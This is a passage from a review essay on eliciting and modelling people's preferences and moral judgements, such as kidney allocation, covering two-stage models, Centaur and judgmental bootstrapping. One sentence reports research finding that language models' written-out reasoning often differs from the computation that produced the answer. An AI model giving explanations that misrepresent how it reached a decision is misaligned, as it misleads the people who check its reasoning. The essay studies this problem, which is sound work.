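Participants also reported that the questions had raised considerations they hadn't thought of. This may be the main benefit of an interview, but it means the interviewer helps form the preferences it records. If people answer the test cases after the interview, accurate predictions may partly reflect the interviewer's influence on them.

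In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tried to make the questions more efficient. A statistical procedure chooses what to ask, and a language model identifies the relevant features and puts the question into ordinary words. In their user studies, the combination worked better than either part alone. But the procedure still has to represent preferences over a set of features, so it could miss a threshold for the same reasons as other forms of active learning.

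*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much longer conversations. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to a well-known social survey. It matched about 69 per cent of their answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model's score was 85 per cent of theirs. Models given only demographic facts reached 71 per cent of the participants' score.

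People's own consistency is a sensible standard for scoring a model's predictions. An interview should also improve predictions more than the same amount of time spent on well-chosen comparisons, and Ellis and Huang's two choices show how hard that may be. But showing that an interview has captured someone's reasoning requires a different kind of test.

*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people to explain each choice and then changing the features they named. In the kidney pair, patient A has two dependents and patient B has one. If a respondent claims to count dependents only as "any or none", removing one of A's dependents should make no difference, while removing B's only dependent should help A. The researcher would need to repeat such questions or use several pairs, because answers to hard comparisons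 are unstable.

If a person's choices contradict their explanation, the same researchers suggest showing the person the conflict and asking whether to correct the model or the decision. Their example is a hiring manager who claims to value educational diversity but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. The manager may have described their own policy inaccurately or failed to follow it, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't show which.

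### Values on cards

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses interviews for a different purpose, to find out what people think a chatbot should attend to and which of those values are wiser. A language model asks a person how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It keeps asking questions until it can write a card describing what the person would pay attention to in that situation. Other participants read stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. Their judgements connect the cards in a "moral graph".

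In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair. These results suggest that people accept the procedure, but they are weak evidence that the cards are accurate, because Hall and his colleagues found that people will endorse, and even defend, moral positions opposite to the ones they had stated.

That experiment suggests a way to check the cards. The researchers could occasionally show a participant a card based on somebody else's interview, with a different value on it. If people accepted these as readily as their own, the approval figures would mean little. The researchers could also interview the same people again with a different language model and see whether they got similar cards.

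The moral graph is meant to record values that people consider wise, including ones they don't yet live by, so predicting a person's past choices would be the wrong test for it. A better test would be to train a chatbot on the graph and ask participants whether its answers follow the values on their cards in situations the interviews didn't cover. Klingefjord and his co-authors left the training for later work.

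## Can a model be built from the steps people take?

Interviews can suggest which steps people take, but predicting their choices requires a formula that contains those steps. Cousins and colleagues designed a two-stage formula based on the procedures that people described in the kidney interviews. An editing rule first turns each feature of each patient into a number, and a fixed rule then combines the numbers into a choice. They fit a separate set of editing rules to each person's choices.

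An editing rule can set a feature to zero if the person ignores it, count dependents only as "any" or "none", or make each extra year of life count for less than the one before. The rule for one feature can depend on another. For example, dependents might count only if the patient is young. Cousins and colleagues mention tallying, deciding by the most important feature, and the Bradley–Terry formula as ways to combine the edited features.

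This description covers a very wide range of models. To narrow the range, the researchers start from five axioms, or assumptions, about a person's choices that don't refer to scores or weights.

### The five axioms

Let H(x, y) be the probability that someone chooses patient x over patient y. In the last two axioms, x′ is patient x with one feature changed, x″ is x with a different feature changed, and x‴ is x with both changes.

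| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Complementarity | The order of the two patients makes no difference | H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x) |
| 2. Weak transitivity | The chances for x against y and for y against z determine the chance for x against z | H(x, z) = f(H(x, y), H(y, z)), with f continuous |
| 3. Codomain span | For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is an alternative that gives exactly that probability | For every x and p there is a y with H(x, y) = p |
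| 4. Noninteractive compositionality | The effects of two separate changes determine the effect of making both | H(x, x‴) = g(H(x, x′), H(x, x″)) |
| 5. Conditionally interactive compositionality | The same, but only for changes to features outside a chosen set ω | As axiom 4, with the features in ω held fixed |

Someone who counts dependents only for young patients violates axiom 4, because the effect of adding a dependent changes with the patient's age. But they can still satisfy axiom 5 if ω contains age.

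Cousins and colleagues describe the first three axioms as properties that many people would want their choices to have. They don't expect the last two to hold for everyone, or even for one person all the time.

### From the axioms to a formula

Complementarity alone is enough to write a person's choices as

H(x, y) = F(h(x) − h(y))

provided that the options can be put in a list. Here h gives each patient a number and F turns the difference into a probability. This looks like a scoring model but places no real restriction on the choices. The proof gives every patient a different power of two, so each difference identifies one pair of patients, and F can assign that pair any probability. With P = 1, Q = 2 and R = 4, the differences P − Q, Q − R and R − P are −1, −2 and 3. If F assigns a high probability to all three, the person chooses in a circle.

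Adding axioms 2 and 3 forces F to be a continuous S-shaped curve, σ, that rises from 0 to 1. The number h is then a real score, and the patient with the higher score is always the more likely choice. Probabilities also combine by addition inside the curve:

H(x, z) = σ(σ⁻¹(H(x, y)) + σ⁻¹(H(y, z)))

If σ is the logistic function and someone chooses A over B 62 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, the score gaps are about 0.5 and 1. The gap between A and C is therefore about 1.5, which gives A an 82 per cent chance of being chosen over C.

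The first three axioms together imply a single underlying score, so the resulting model excludes circular choices, although weak transitivity alone does not assume such a score, as Cousins and colleagues stress. The implication depends on the third axiom, codomain span, which the researchers call a technical condition. Suppose there are only three options, and a person chooses P over Q, Q over R and R over P two-thirds of the time each. These choices satisfy axioms 1 and 2, because the same f works for all three comparisons. Axiom 3 rules them out, but it requires infinitely many options, and Study One had only 81 possible patients. Applying the result to the survey therefore means imagining a continuous range of patients between the ones that people judged.

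With axiom 4 as well, the score becomes a sum of separate contributions, which gives the additive form:

H(x, y) = σ([h₁(x₁) − h₁(y₁)] + … + [hₙ(xₙ) − hₙ(yₙ)])

Each hᵢ is the editing rule for one feature. Statisticians call this kind of formula a generalized additive model. Replacing axiom 4 with axiom 5 gives the conditional form, in which hᵢ(xᵢ) becomes hᵢ(xᵢ, x_ω). For example, if age is in ω, the dependents feature can have one editing rule for young patients and another for old ones.

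The usual linear model is a special case of the additive form. If every editing rule is a straight line, hᵢ(xᵢ) = wᵢxᵢ, the expression inside σ becomes

w₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

If σ is logistic, this model is logistic regression on the differences between the patients, or equivalently the linear Bradley–Terry model. If σ is the cumulative normal curve, it is probit regression. Cousins and colleagues drop the assumption of linearity and require only that increasing a feature either never hurts a patient or never helps them. This allows for thresholds and diminishing returns.

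They also prove that σ must be logistic if adding a third option never changes the odds between the other two. They caution that this result is only as interesting as its assumption is believable, and the camera experiment described earlier is one reason to doubt that assumption.

### Five simulated people judge the kidney pair

Cousins and colleagues tested whether the fitting procedure could recover known rules by simulating five decision-makers, DM1 to DM5, using procedures from the interviews. Each judged 1,000 pairs of patients described by dependents, life-years to gain, years of waiting and past crimes. The table applies the five decision-makers' rules to the kidney pair, assuming neither patient has committed a crime and using natural logarithms.

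| Simulated person | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DM1 | One point for more life-years, one for having any dependents, one for waiting over six years; then random error | Tie, 2 to 2 |
| DM2 | Any dependents, then more life-years, then longer wait | A |
| DM3 | Logarithm of life-years rounded down, plus number of dependents, plus one for waiting at least five years | A, 6 to 4 |
| DM4 | Higher rounded logarithm of life-years, then more dependents, then longer wait | A |
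| DM5 | Tally the features | A |

DM1 gives patient A a point for gaining 25 years to B's 20, both patients a point for having dependents, and B a point for waiting seven years. It then adds a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, to the difference between the totals. Here the difference is zero, so the error alone determines the choice, and DM1 chooses each patient half the time. If A had also waited seven years, A would lead by one point and DM1 would choose A 84 per cent of the time.

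The two-stage model recovered the main thresholds in DM1's rule. Its learned value for dependents rose between zero and one, and its value for waiting time rose after six years. Neither threshold was easy to read from a logistic regression or decision tree. The two-stage model predicted 76 per cent of DM1's choices, compared with 74 per cent for logistic regression and 68 per cent for the tree. These figures look low partly because DM1's choices are noisy. Even someone who knew the exact rule would predict only half of the ties correctly.

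### Testing the models on real choices

Cousins and colleagues used real choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in Study One and 40 in Study Two. They removed the repeated scenarios, which left an average of 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. For each person, they fitted the models to 70 per cent of the answers, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

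The fitting procedure assigned a number to each value of each feature. For real participants, it also chose one condition feature by testing the alternatives on part of the training data. A small penalty discouraged the editing rules from differing too much between values of that feature. Cousins and colleagues point out that the two patients share the same editing rules, so the model needs half as many rules as one that treats them separately.

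| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | – |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural network | 90% | 78% | 77% |

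The two-stage model and logistic regression predict real people's choices almost equally well. The one-point advantage in Study Two is small compared with the standard deviation between participants, which is about five points. People's own inconsistency may prevent any model from getting much above 90 per cent accuracy, and the scenarios where the two models are most likely to make different predictions may be rare in a random set.

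The two-stage model does better on the simulated people, beating logistic regression by four points, except on DM5, the tallier, where it did not beat the other methods. The additive model with smooth curves comes within one point of the two-stage model. This is unsurprising because the researchers switched off the condition feature for the simulations, which made the two-stage model an additive model too, with a different kind of curve. DM5 can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Neither logistic regression nor the two-stage model can represent such a cycle, so more flexible editing rules may not have helped much.

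The two-stage model also needed fewer training answers than the other models to reach high accuracy, especially for the simulated people. This could help in surveys, since respondents get tired.

The 78 per cent for Bradley–Terry in Study Two is weak evidence against the standard model. According to the appendix, that baseline calculated each patient's score with a two-layer neural network, fitted with a software package for pairwise comparisons. The linear Bradley–Terry model appears in the table as logistic regression, which scored 89 per cent. The appendix doesn't explain why the neural network did so badly. A network should be able to approximate a weighted sum, so the problem was probably in the fitting. Study Two described patients by five features instead of four and had fewer answers per person, so the network may have fitted noise in the training data.

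### The rules learned for participant P4

The case for the two-stage model therefore depends on what we can learn from its editing rules. Cousins and colleagues illustrate this with P4, a participant in Study One.

According to the fitted model, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. The first dependent made much more difference than the second. The decades of life a patient stood to gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. For some numbers of dependents, the model also had thresholds in how P4 treated drinking and decades of life.

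Logistic regression showed which features mattered most and that crimes hardly counted, but missed the rest. A decision tree captured the importance of dependents and drinking, the jump at the first dependent, and the link between dependents and decades of life. The two-stage model predicted 78 per cent of P4's held-back choices, logistic regression 76 per cent and the tree 70 per cent. With about 115 answers in each test, the gap between the first two is about two answers, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the more detailed two-stage model.

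The description could still be right, and it makes testable predictions. If two patients each have one child and differ only in how long they would live, P4 should have no clear preference. If neither has children, P4 should favour the one who would live longer. A researcher could put several such pairs to P4 and then ask about the difference. Even if the predictions held, the same editing rule would fit whether P4 believes that a parent's claim doesn't depend on how long they will live or simply stops reading about life expectancy after seeing that a patient has children.

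Nobody asked P4 whether the learned rules were correct. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to test how well people understand and trust these models, and their paper doesn't include any. They could check the learned rules in the simulations because they had written the true rules themselves, but they had nothing comparable for the 55 real participants.

### Steps that the additive form leaves out

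Some of the steps people described in the interviews can't be editing rules, because they compare the two patients. Suppose someone ignores differences in waiting time of two years or less. Waits of three and five years then count as equal, so h(3) = h(5). Waits of five and seven years also count as equal, so h(5) = h(7). But then h(3) = h(7), so the model also has to ignore a four-year difference. An editing rule with a cut-off at six years would avoid this, but it would treat five and seven years as different.

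The rule "one point to whoever has more" causes a similar problem when a feature has three or more levels. If the highest level beats the middle by one point and the middle beats the lowest by one, the additive form has to put the highest two points ahead of the lowest, but the person's rule puts it only one point ahead.

DM1 uses such a rule for life-years. Suppose the kidney pair is joined by a third patient, C, who would gain 30 years, has one dependent and has waited five years. DM1 ties A with B, and B with C, at two points each. But C beats A by two points to one, and DM1 chooses C 84 per cent of the time. A model with one score per patient would have to give all three equal scores to match the two ties, and would then predict an even split between A and C. The model proposed by Cousins and colleagues therefore can't fully reproduce the choices of DM1, the simulated person they use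 to demonstrate it.

In his 1969 paper on circular preferences, Tversky described a model that can represent these rules. He called it the additive-difference model. It compares the patients one feature at a time, transforms each difference, and only then adds up:

total = φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ))

The person chooses x if the total is positive. Each uᵢ works like an editing rule, and each φᵢ determines how much a difference of a given size counts. Swapping the patients changes the sign of every φᵢ, so the patients' order still doesn't affect the choice.

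| Shape of φ | Procedure it represents |
|---|---|
| A straight line | The additive form |
| Zero for small differences, then rising | Ignoring small gaps |
| +1 for any lead, −1 for any deficit | Tallying |

In the worked kidney example, the weighted sum gave patient A a lead of 0.5 after subtracting 0.6 for B's two extra years of waiting. If φ is zero for gaps of up to two years, nothing is subtracted and A leads by 1.1. The logistic function then gives A a 75 per cent chance, up from 62 per cent. A gap of four years could still count in full.

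Tversky proved that, with three or more features that vary continuously, this model is sure to avoid circular preferences only if every φ is a straight line. Any other shape allows choices that no set of scores can reproduce. Allowing such choices makes the model more realistic but harder to use, because an algorithm can't always rank a waiting list if P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. The model also needs more data, since fitting it means estimating how each difference counts as well as how each value counts.

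The original two-stage description allowed such a model, because its combining rule could be any function of the edited features, including tallying. The axioms then narrowed the rule to a difference between two sums. Cousins and colleagues call the combining rule in their experiments tallying, but it averages the edited values instead of counting the features on which each patient leads. They also say that their axioms describe an ideal process, which people don't always follow. So the model may match an idealized version of someone's reasoning but miss steps they actually take.

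In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues similarly object that Bradley–Terry models leave out the influence of the available alternatives on a choice. This influence arises because people contrast the options when they evaluate them. Cognitive scientists have models of this, but fitting them directly takes too much computation, so researchers who infer preferences have usually used simpler formulas. De Peuter and colleagues instead use an approximation to a cognitive model that is fast enough for inferring preferences.

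### Modelling how a decision unfolds

A drift-diffusion model is the kind described earlier, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. The evidence moves randomly, with a steady drift towards the option the person prefers. If v is the speed of the drift towards A, a is the distance from the start to each boundary, and the random movement has a standard size,

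P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is a Bradley–Terry model in which the score gap is 2av. A drift of 0.25 and boundaries at a distance of 1 give the kidney pair's gap of 0.5, so the person chooses A 62 per cent of the time and takes 0.98 units of time on average. If the same person waits for twice as much evidence, the chance of choosing A rises to 73 per cent and the average time rises to 3.7 units.

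A Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for caution, so it would represent that change as a stronger preference for A. Researchers can use response times to distinguish caution from strength of preference. This could matter when a survey includes both hurried and careful respondents with the same underlying preferences.

But a drift-diffusion model doesn't explain how someone gets from five lines about a patient to a drift of 0.25. Cousins and colleagues calculated the drift with a linear formula, so their version also assumed that people add up weighted features. It scored 89 per cent in Study One and 88 per cent in Study Two, about the same as logistic regression without response times. A researcher could combine the two approaches by calculating the drift with editing rules, although a threshold learned this way would need the same checks as P4's.

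### Building theories into neural networks

Another approach uses psychological theory to limit what a neural network learns. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues first trained a network on artificial choices between gambles, generated by an existing psychological model, and then adjusted it using real people's choices. The network therefore began with a rough account of human behaviour and needed less human data to improve on it. However, the second round of training did not require the network to keep to the theory's steps, and as Cousins and colleagues note, the aim was accurate prediction.

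Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues built the theory into the structure of the network in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). One version had to multiply the value of each prize by its probability and add up the results, but could learn any curve for the value of money. Other versions dropped some of these restrictions. Choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles let the researchers measure how much each restriction reduced accuracy. Networks predicted choices better when the value of one gamble could depend on the other, which is evidence against giving each option a single score.

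This is a good way to compare theories because the networks can find the best curve each theory allows, so a theory can't fail just because the researcher chose the wrong curve. But the method needs far more choices than one person can provide. Cousins and colleagues object that it tests theories of how people choose without offering a way to learn an individual's procedure. If half the respondents tally and the other half go by life-years, a network fitted to everyone might predict the overall split well but describe neither group.

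### Does Centaur capture how people think?

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's responses so far, Centaur predicts the next response.

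Centaur's predictions are very good. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critical commentary, reports that it beat existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues report that it also did well with participants it hadn't seen, altered versions of familiar experiments, and entirely new domains. Further training also made the model's internal activity slightly better at predicting people's brain activity while they read sentences.

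Researchers disagree about what these successes show. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes the disputed inference, which takes a model's ability to reproduce human behaviour as a sign that it works in similar ways to the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It also notes that an earlier draft of the Centaur paper presented the model as the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the published version toned down. Binz and colleagues say in their conclusion that the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory.

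Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. They used the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from the results which trees grow well in each. Liu and Ding tried three changes to the text that Centaur received:

| What Centaur received | Did it beat the specialised cognitive models? |
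|---|---|
| The description of each trial, without the instructions | Yes, on all four tasks |
| The same, with a false instruction always to answer J | Yes, on all four tasks |
| Only the participant's sequence of key presses | Yes, on two of the four tasks |

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of these versions, so it uses the information they leave out. An earlier study by Xie and Zhu had also found that Centaur still far outperformed the cognitive models without crucial parts of the instructions.

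Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat their last response. The false instruction is the weakest part of this argument. Centaur was supposed to predict what a participant did, and the text showed participants pressing other keys, which was good evidence that they would go on ignoring the instruction. Continuing to predict accurately could therefore be a sensible response.

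The test with only key presses is much stronger evidence against the idea that accuracy reveals a shared process. Centaur can't be reproducing a person's reasoning about trees, gardens or rewards when it has no information about them. If it can still predict choices better than a cognitive model on two tasks, its higher accuracy on the full version doesn't show that it has captured that reasoning. The cognitive models may lack a term for habits such as repeating a key, which are real but have little to do with how people decide where to plant a tree.

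Centaur might still be useful for planning experiments. Musslick (2025) compares what a reliable simulator of participants could do for the behavioural sciences with what AlphaFold has done for predicting protein structures. But simulating a participant is harder than predicting their next response, because the model has to produce a whole session, basing each response on its own earlier ones instead of a real participant's. Small errors can therefore build up.

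Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to help find a procedure that people could read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' positive or negative ratings of each. The experts' reliability ranged from 60 to 90 per cent. The researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

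The researchers turned this suggestion into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The formula scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. When the researchers replaced the strict two-step rule with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert, the score fell to 71.7.

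Researchers can use Centaur to find which choices are predictable, then look for what their own formula has missed. This works even if Centaur doesn't think like a person. The resulting formula is short enough for a participant to read and dispute, unlike Centaur's 70 billion parameters.

Binz and colleagues take the result as a sign that people combine heuristics instead of weighing all the ratings. But each rating was only positive or negative, so a weighted sum can reproduce either heuristic, as in the earlier examples. A mixture of the two heuristics may be hard to distinguish from a weighted sum with moderately unequal weights. Recording which ratings people uncover, and in what order, could help separate them, because someone who has already found that the most reliable expert favours one product may still count the rest.

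## Should an AI system copy the way people judge?

Building models from the steps people take to reach a judgement only makes sense if an AI that reasons like them is worth having. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues argue that it often is. They claim that many people prefer to delegate to an AI that reasons as they would with enough time and information, and that can truthfully report its reasoning. This may be the only kind of AI that some people, organisations or governments will trust to act alone when the stakes are high, though the researchers don't think it is always best.

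### Trust, reasons and a process to check

People seem more willing to hand decisions to a system that reasons as they do. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Summerville and colleagues, in which online participants and experts in military triage were more willing to delegate medical decisions to an AI they thought decided as they would. In another study, dermatologists trusted a system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped with their own. A system that shares someone's reasons will usually reach the same decisions, so it takes a careful experiment to show that people care about the reasons themselves.

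The match doesn't have to be exact. Medics said they would let a colleague with a different tolerance for personal risk make triage decisions, as long as it was within the normal professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put their own group first. The medics seem to have wanted a colleague's reasoning to stay within certain limits.

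Willingness to delegate to a system also doesn't show that the system deserves trust. One person in the researchers' survey wrote that seeing human-like reasoning about a health question "makes me more likely to accept the AI's reasoning or decision". A familiar explanation could make people more likely to accept a decision even when it is wrong.

In moral decisions, people may care about why a system chose as well as what it chose. Suppose two systems both give a kidney to patient A instead of patient B, one because A would gain more years of life and the other because A is thinner. B's family might accept the first reason and be outraged by the second. Phillips and Malle (2025) also found that people forgive an AI's errors more readily if they think it follows sound ethical principles. This is a good argument for a system that acts on acceptable reasons, but the user's own reasons may not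 be acceptable. If a doctor passes over obese patients out of distaste, a system that faithfully copies the doctor's judgment will pass them over too.

Cousins and colleagues argue that when there is no right answer to check a model against, people have to check its decision process. This supports using a process that people can inspect, but it need not be the process they use themselves. A hospital could easily inspect a table of points for life-years and waiting time, even if nobody on its staff thought in points.

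A process can be inspectable without being human-like, so the argument for a human-like one also depends on the premise that people understand familiar reasoning more easily. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly, but they cite indirect evidence, including a study in which experts struggled with explanations that didn't follow their field's usual way of reasoning.

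Checking also requires the explanation to be true. Barez and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation that produced the answer. A chatbot could therefore explain its answer as a thoughtful doctor would but have reached it in some other way.

### A survey of what people want

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had asked people directly whether they wanted an AI to think like them. They recruited 150 people in the United States online, and excluded eight who took an unusually short or long time. Participants read about three systems. The first could not accurately explain its decisions. The second could, but its reasoning was very different from the participant's own and might feel foreign. The third could also explain its decisions accurately, and its designers meant it to mirror how "a thoughtful, informed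 person" would approach the problem.

When asked to assume that all three were equally accurate, 86.6 per cent of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-like system. That is an easy condition to meet, because one situation is enough. Participants then chose a system for each of 16 uses. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like system for five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, decisions about bail and military targeting. Participants leaned towards the system with foreign reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud. They were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings.

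This pattern fits the argument about checking, since people mostly wanted human-like reasoning where there is no agreed way to score the answer. But it also makes the assumption of equal accuracy hard to interpret. The question defined accuracy as how often a system makes correct decisions, and it is unclear what counts as a correct decision in a moral dilemma.

The wording also favoured the human-like system, since few people would choose foreign reasoning over that of a thoughtful, informed person. The description of the human-like system left out the shortcuts and changes of mind found in the kidney studies, and it did not specify that the system would reason like the participant. When participants described situations in which they would prefer this system, many asked for an explanation, which the system with foreign reasoning would also have given. One wrote, "I would prefer to know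 the process it used to come to the conclusion."

A later question, in which participants ranked systems for kidney allocation and self-driving cars, provides better evidence. It defined accuracy as matching the decisions they would make themselves with enough time and information. Participants generally ranked a human-like system that could not be modified above a modifiable system with foreign reasoning. Both systems were easy to understand, so these participants apparently wanted more than a clear explanation.

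The researchers also asked how much various qualities would increase people's trust in an AI, first when little was at stake and then when a lot was. This table shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose.

| Quality of the AI | Rise when the stakes were high |
|---|---|
| Explains its decisions clearly | 0.80 |
| Corrects systematic errors or biases | 0.76 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 |
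| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 |
| Decides as the user would with enough time and information | 0.37 |

When the stakes were high, the importance rating for resembling the user rose, but by less than any other rating. The rating for correcting errors the user would be prone to make rose twice as much. A system can't both copy people's actual decisions and correct the mistakes in them.

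The researchers asked people only once about imaginary systems, so the answers may be as unstable and as sensitive to wording as those in any other preference survey. People were told to assume the systems were equally accurate, so the results can't show whether anyone would accept even one extra mistake in exchange for human-like reasoning. To find out, researchers could let people delegate real decisions to systems with different track records, then repeat the test some weeks later with different descriptions.

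### When a model beats the person it imitates

A model can make better decisions than the person it copies, even if it works differently. In a technique called judgmental bootstrapping, psychologists fit a weighted sum to an expert's judgements, then use the formula in the expert's place.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a model of a person's judgements could be more accurate than the person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each judged from 11 personality scores whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's judgements and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. Eighty-six per cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.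 When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

He explained the result with an equation that separates two parts of a judge's accuracy:

judge's accuracy = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

model's accuracy = G × E

Here E is how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnoses, and S is how well another weighted sum of the scores can predict the judge's answers. G is the correlation between those two sums. C measures whether the judge picks up real patterns that a weighted sum misses.

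For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, E was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency and departures from the weighted sum reduce this to 0.24, and the real patterns add back a little under 0.05, which gives roughly the observed 0.28. The psychologists knew something that the models left out, but they lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that knowledge.

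Goldberg attributes the inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. Averaging can also remove it. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' judgements of each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so the model mainly lost useful patterns. In such cases, a model that captured those patterns could do better than a weighted sum, which is a reason to favour cognitive faithfulness.

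Other studies found similar gains. Dawes reports that in the five prediction tasks described earlier, the models' average correlations with the outcomes were 0.03 to 0.17 higher than the judges' own. In one of these tasks, a graduate admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students. A model of the committee reached 0.25, though only 23 students had committee ratings that could be compared. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of forecasting research, counts eight comparisons in which the model was more accurate than the expert, one in which it was less accurate and two ties. Colin Camerer concluded in 1981 that the technique should improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

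Dawes knew of one published study in which models of people's judgments did not predict better than the people themselves. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the firms, and the models fitted to their judgments were right about 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled some very unevenly distributed financial ratios and refitted the models, and 72 per cent of the new models beat the officers they were based on. So a model's advantage can depend on how the researcher prepares the data.

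Bootstrapping removes random errors but keeps systematic ones. If all the judges overrate a useless test score, models of those judges will too. When the outcomes are known, fitting the weights to them directly works better. For the psychiatric patients, Dawes reports that such weights reached 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.31 for models of the psychologists.

All these results depend on having a correct answer. Goldberg intended his method for situations without reliable outcome data, such as a suicide prevention centre that rarely learns what happened to its callers. He had to test it where the diagnoses were known, and assumed that the result would carry over. That assumption is reasonable for the callers, because each either does or doesn't attempt suicide, whether or not the centre finds out. But no later event can show that patient A deserved the kidney more than patient B. The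 hospital can find out whether it predicted their survival correctly, but survival can't show how much two extra years of waiting should count.

When a question has no correct answer, a model can be more consistent than the person but not more accurate. Suppose a respondent usually chooses A, and a model always does. If the occasional answers for B were slips, the model is an improvement. But if the respondent gave those answers after noticing B's longer wait and thinking harder, the model has removed the respondent's most careful judgements.

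A study of Hodgkin's disease suggests that an AI system should copy only part of what experts do. In 1972, Hillel Einhorn reported that doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long 193 patients survived, but a statistical model did when it combined the features that the same doctors had identified in the biopsies. Dawes concludes that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In kidney allocation, though, how to combine life-years with waiting time is itself the moral question, so a statistician can't find better weights by looking at survival records.

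### Is accurate prediction enough?

Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) is the best-known defence of the view that a theory should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. On this view, there is no need to ask how a model works if it predicts well. In Friedman's example, an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths. Those formulas predict his shots well, although he doesn't calculate anything.

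Paul Samuelson objected that false assumptions are always a defect in a theory. Daniel Hausman later compared Friedman's test to judging a used car only by a road test. Even a buyer who cares only about how the car will run should look under the bonnet, because the road test can't cover every condition. Similarly, the weighted sum that imitated a strict ranking failed only when the features took a wider range of values. A researcher who knew that the respondent was ranking features would have seen this risk before collecting any new choices.

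Friedman's position is still sensible for a recommender system that constantly gets new data and whose mistakes do little harm. Predictive accuracy also remains a useful test for anyone who wants cognitive faithfulness. As Dawes notes, understanding a process is different from predicting it, but few people would claim to understand a process they couldn't predict at all.

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues discuss the related view that trust in AI should depend mainly on objective performance. They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but reply that people still want an AI to think like them in some important contexts. Their reply would be stronger if they first pointed out that moral questions such as kidney allocation have no right answer to check the system against. To judge an allocation system by its performance, people must first decide what counts as performing well,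 and that depends on the same moral judgements the system is supposed to model.

Critics also worry that human-like models will be less accurate. The researchers answer that there is no principled reason for this, and cite the two-stage kidney models, which predicted people's choices as well as the alternative models did. But this result only measures accuracy in predicting what people would choose. A human-like system for diagnosing disease could predict a doctor's diagnoses perfectly and still miss tumours that a different method would find.

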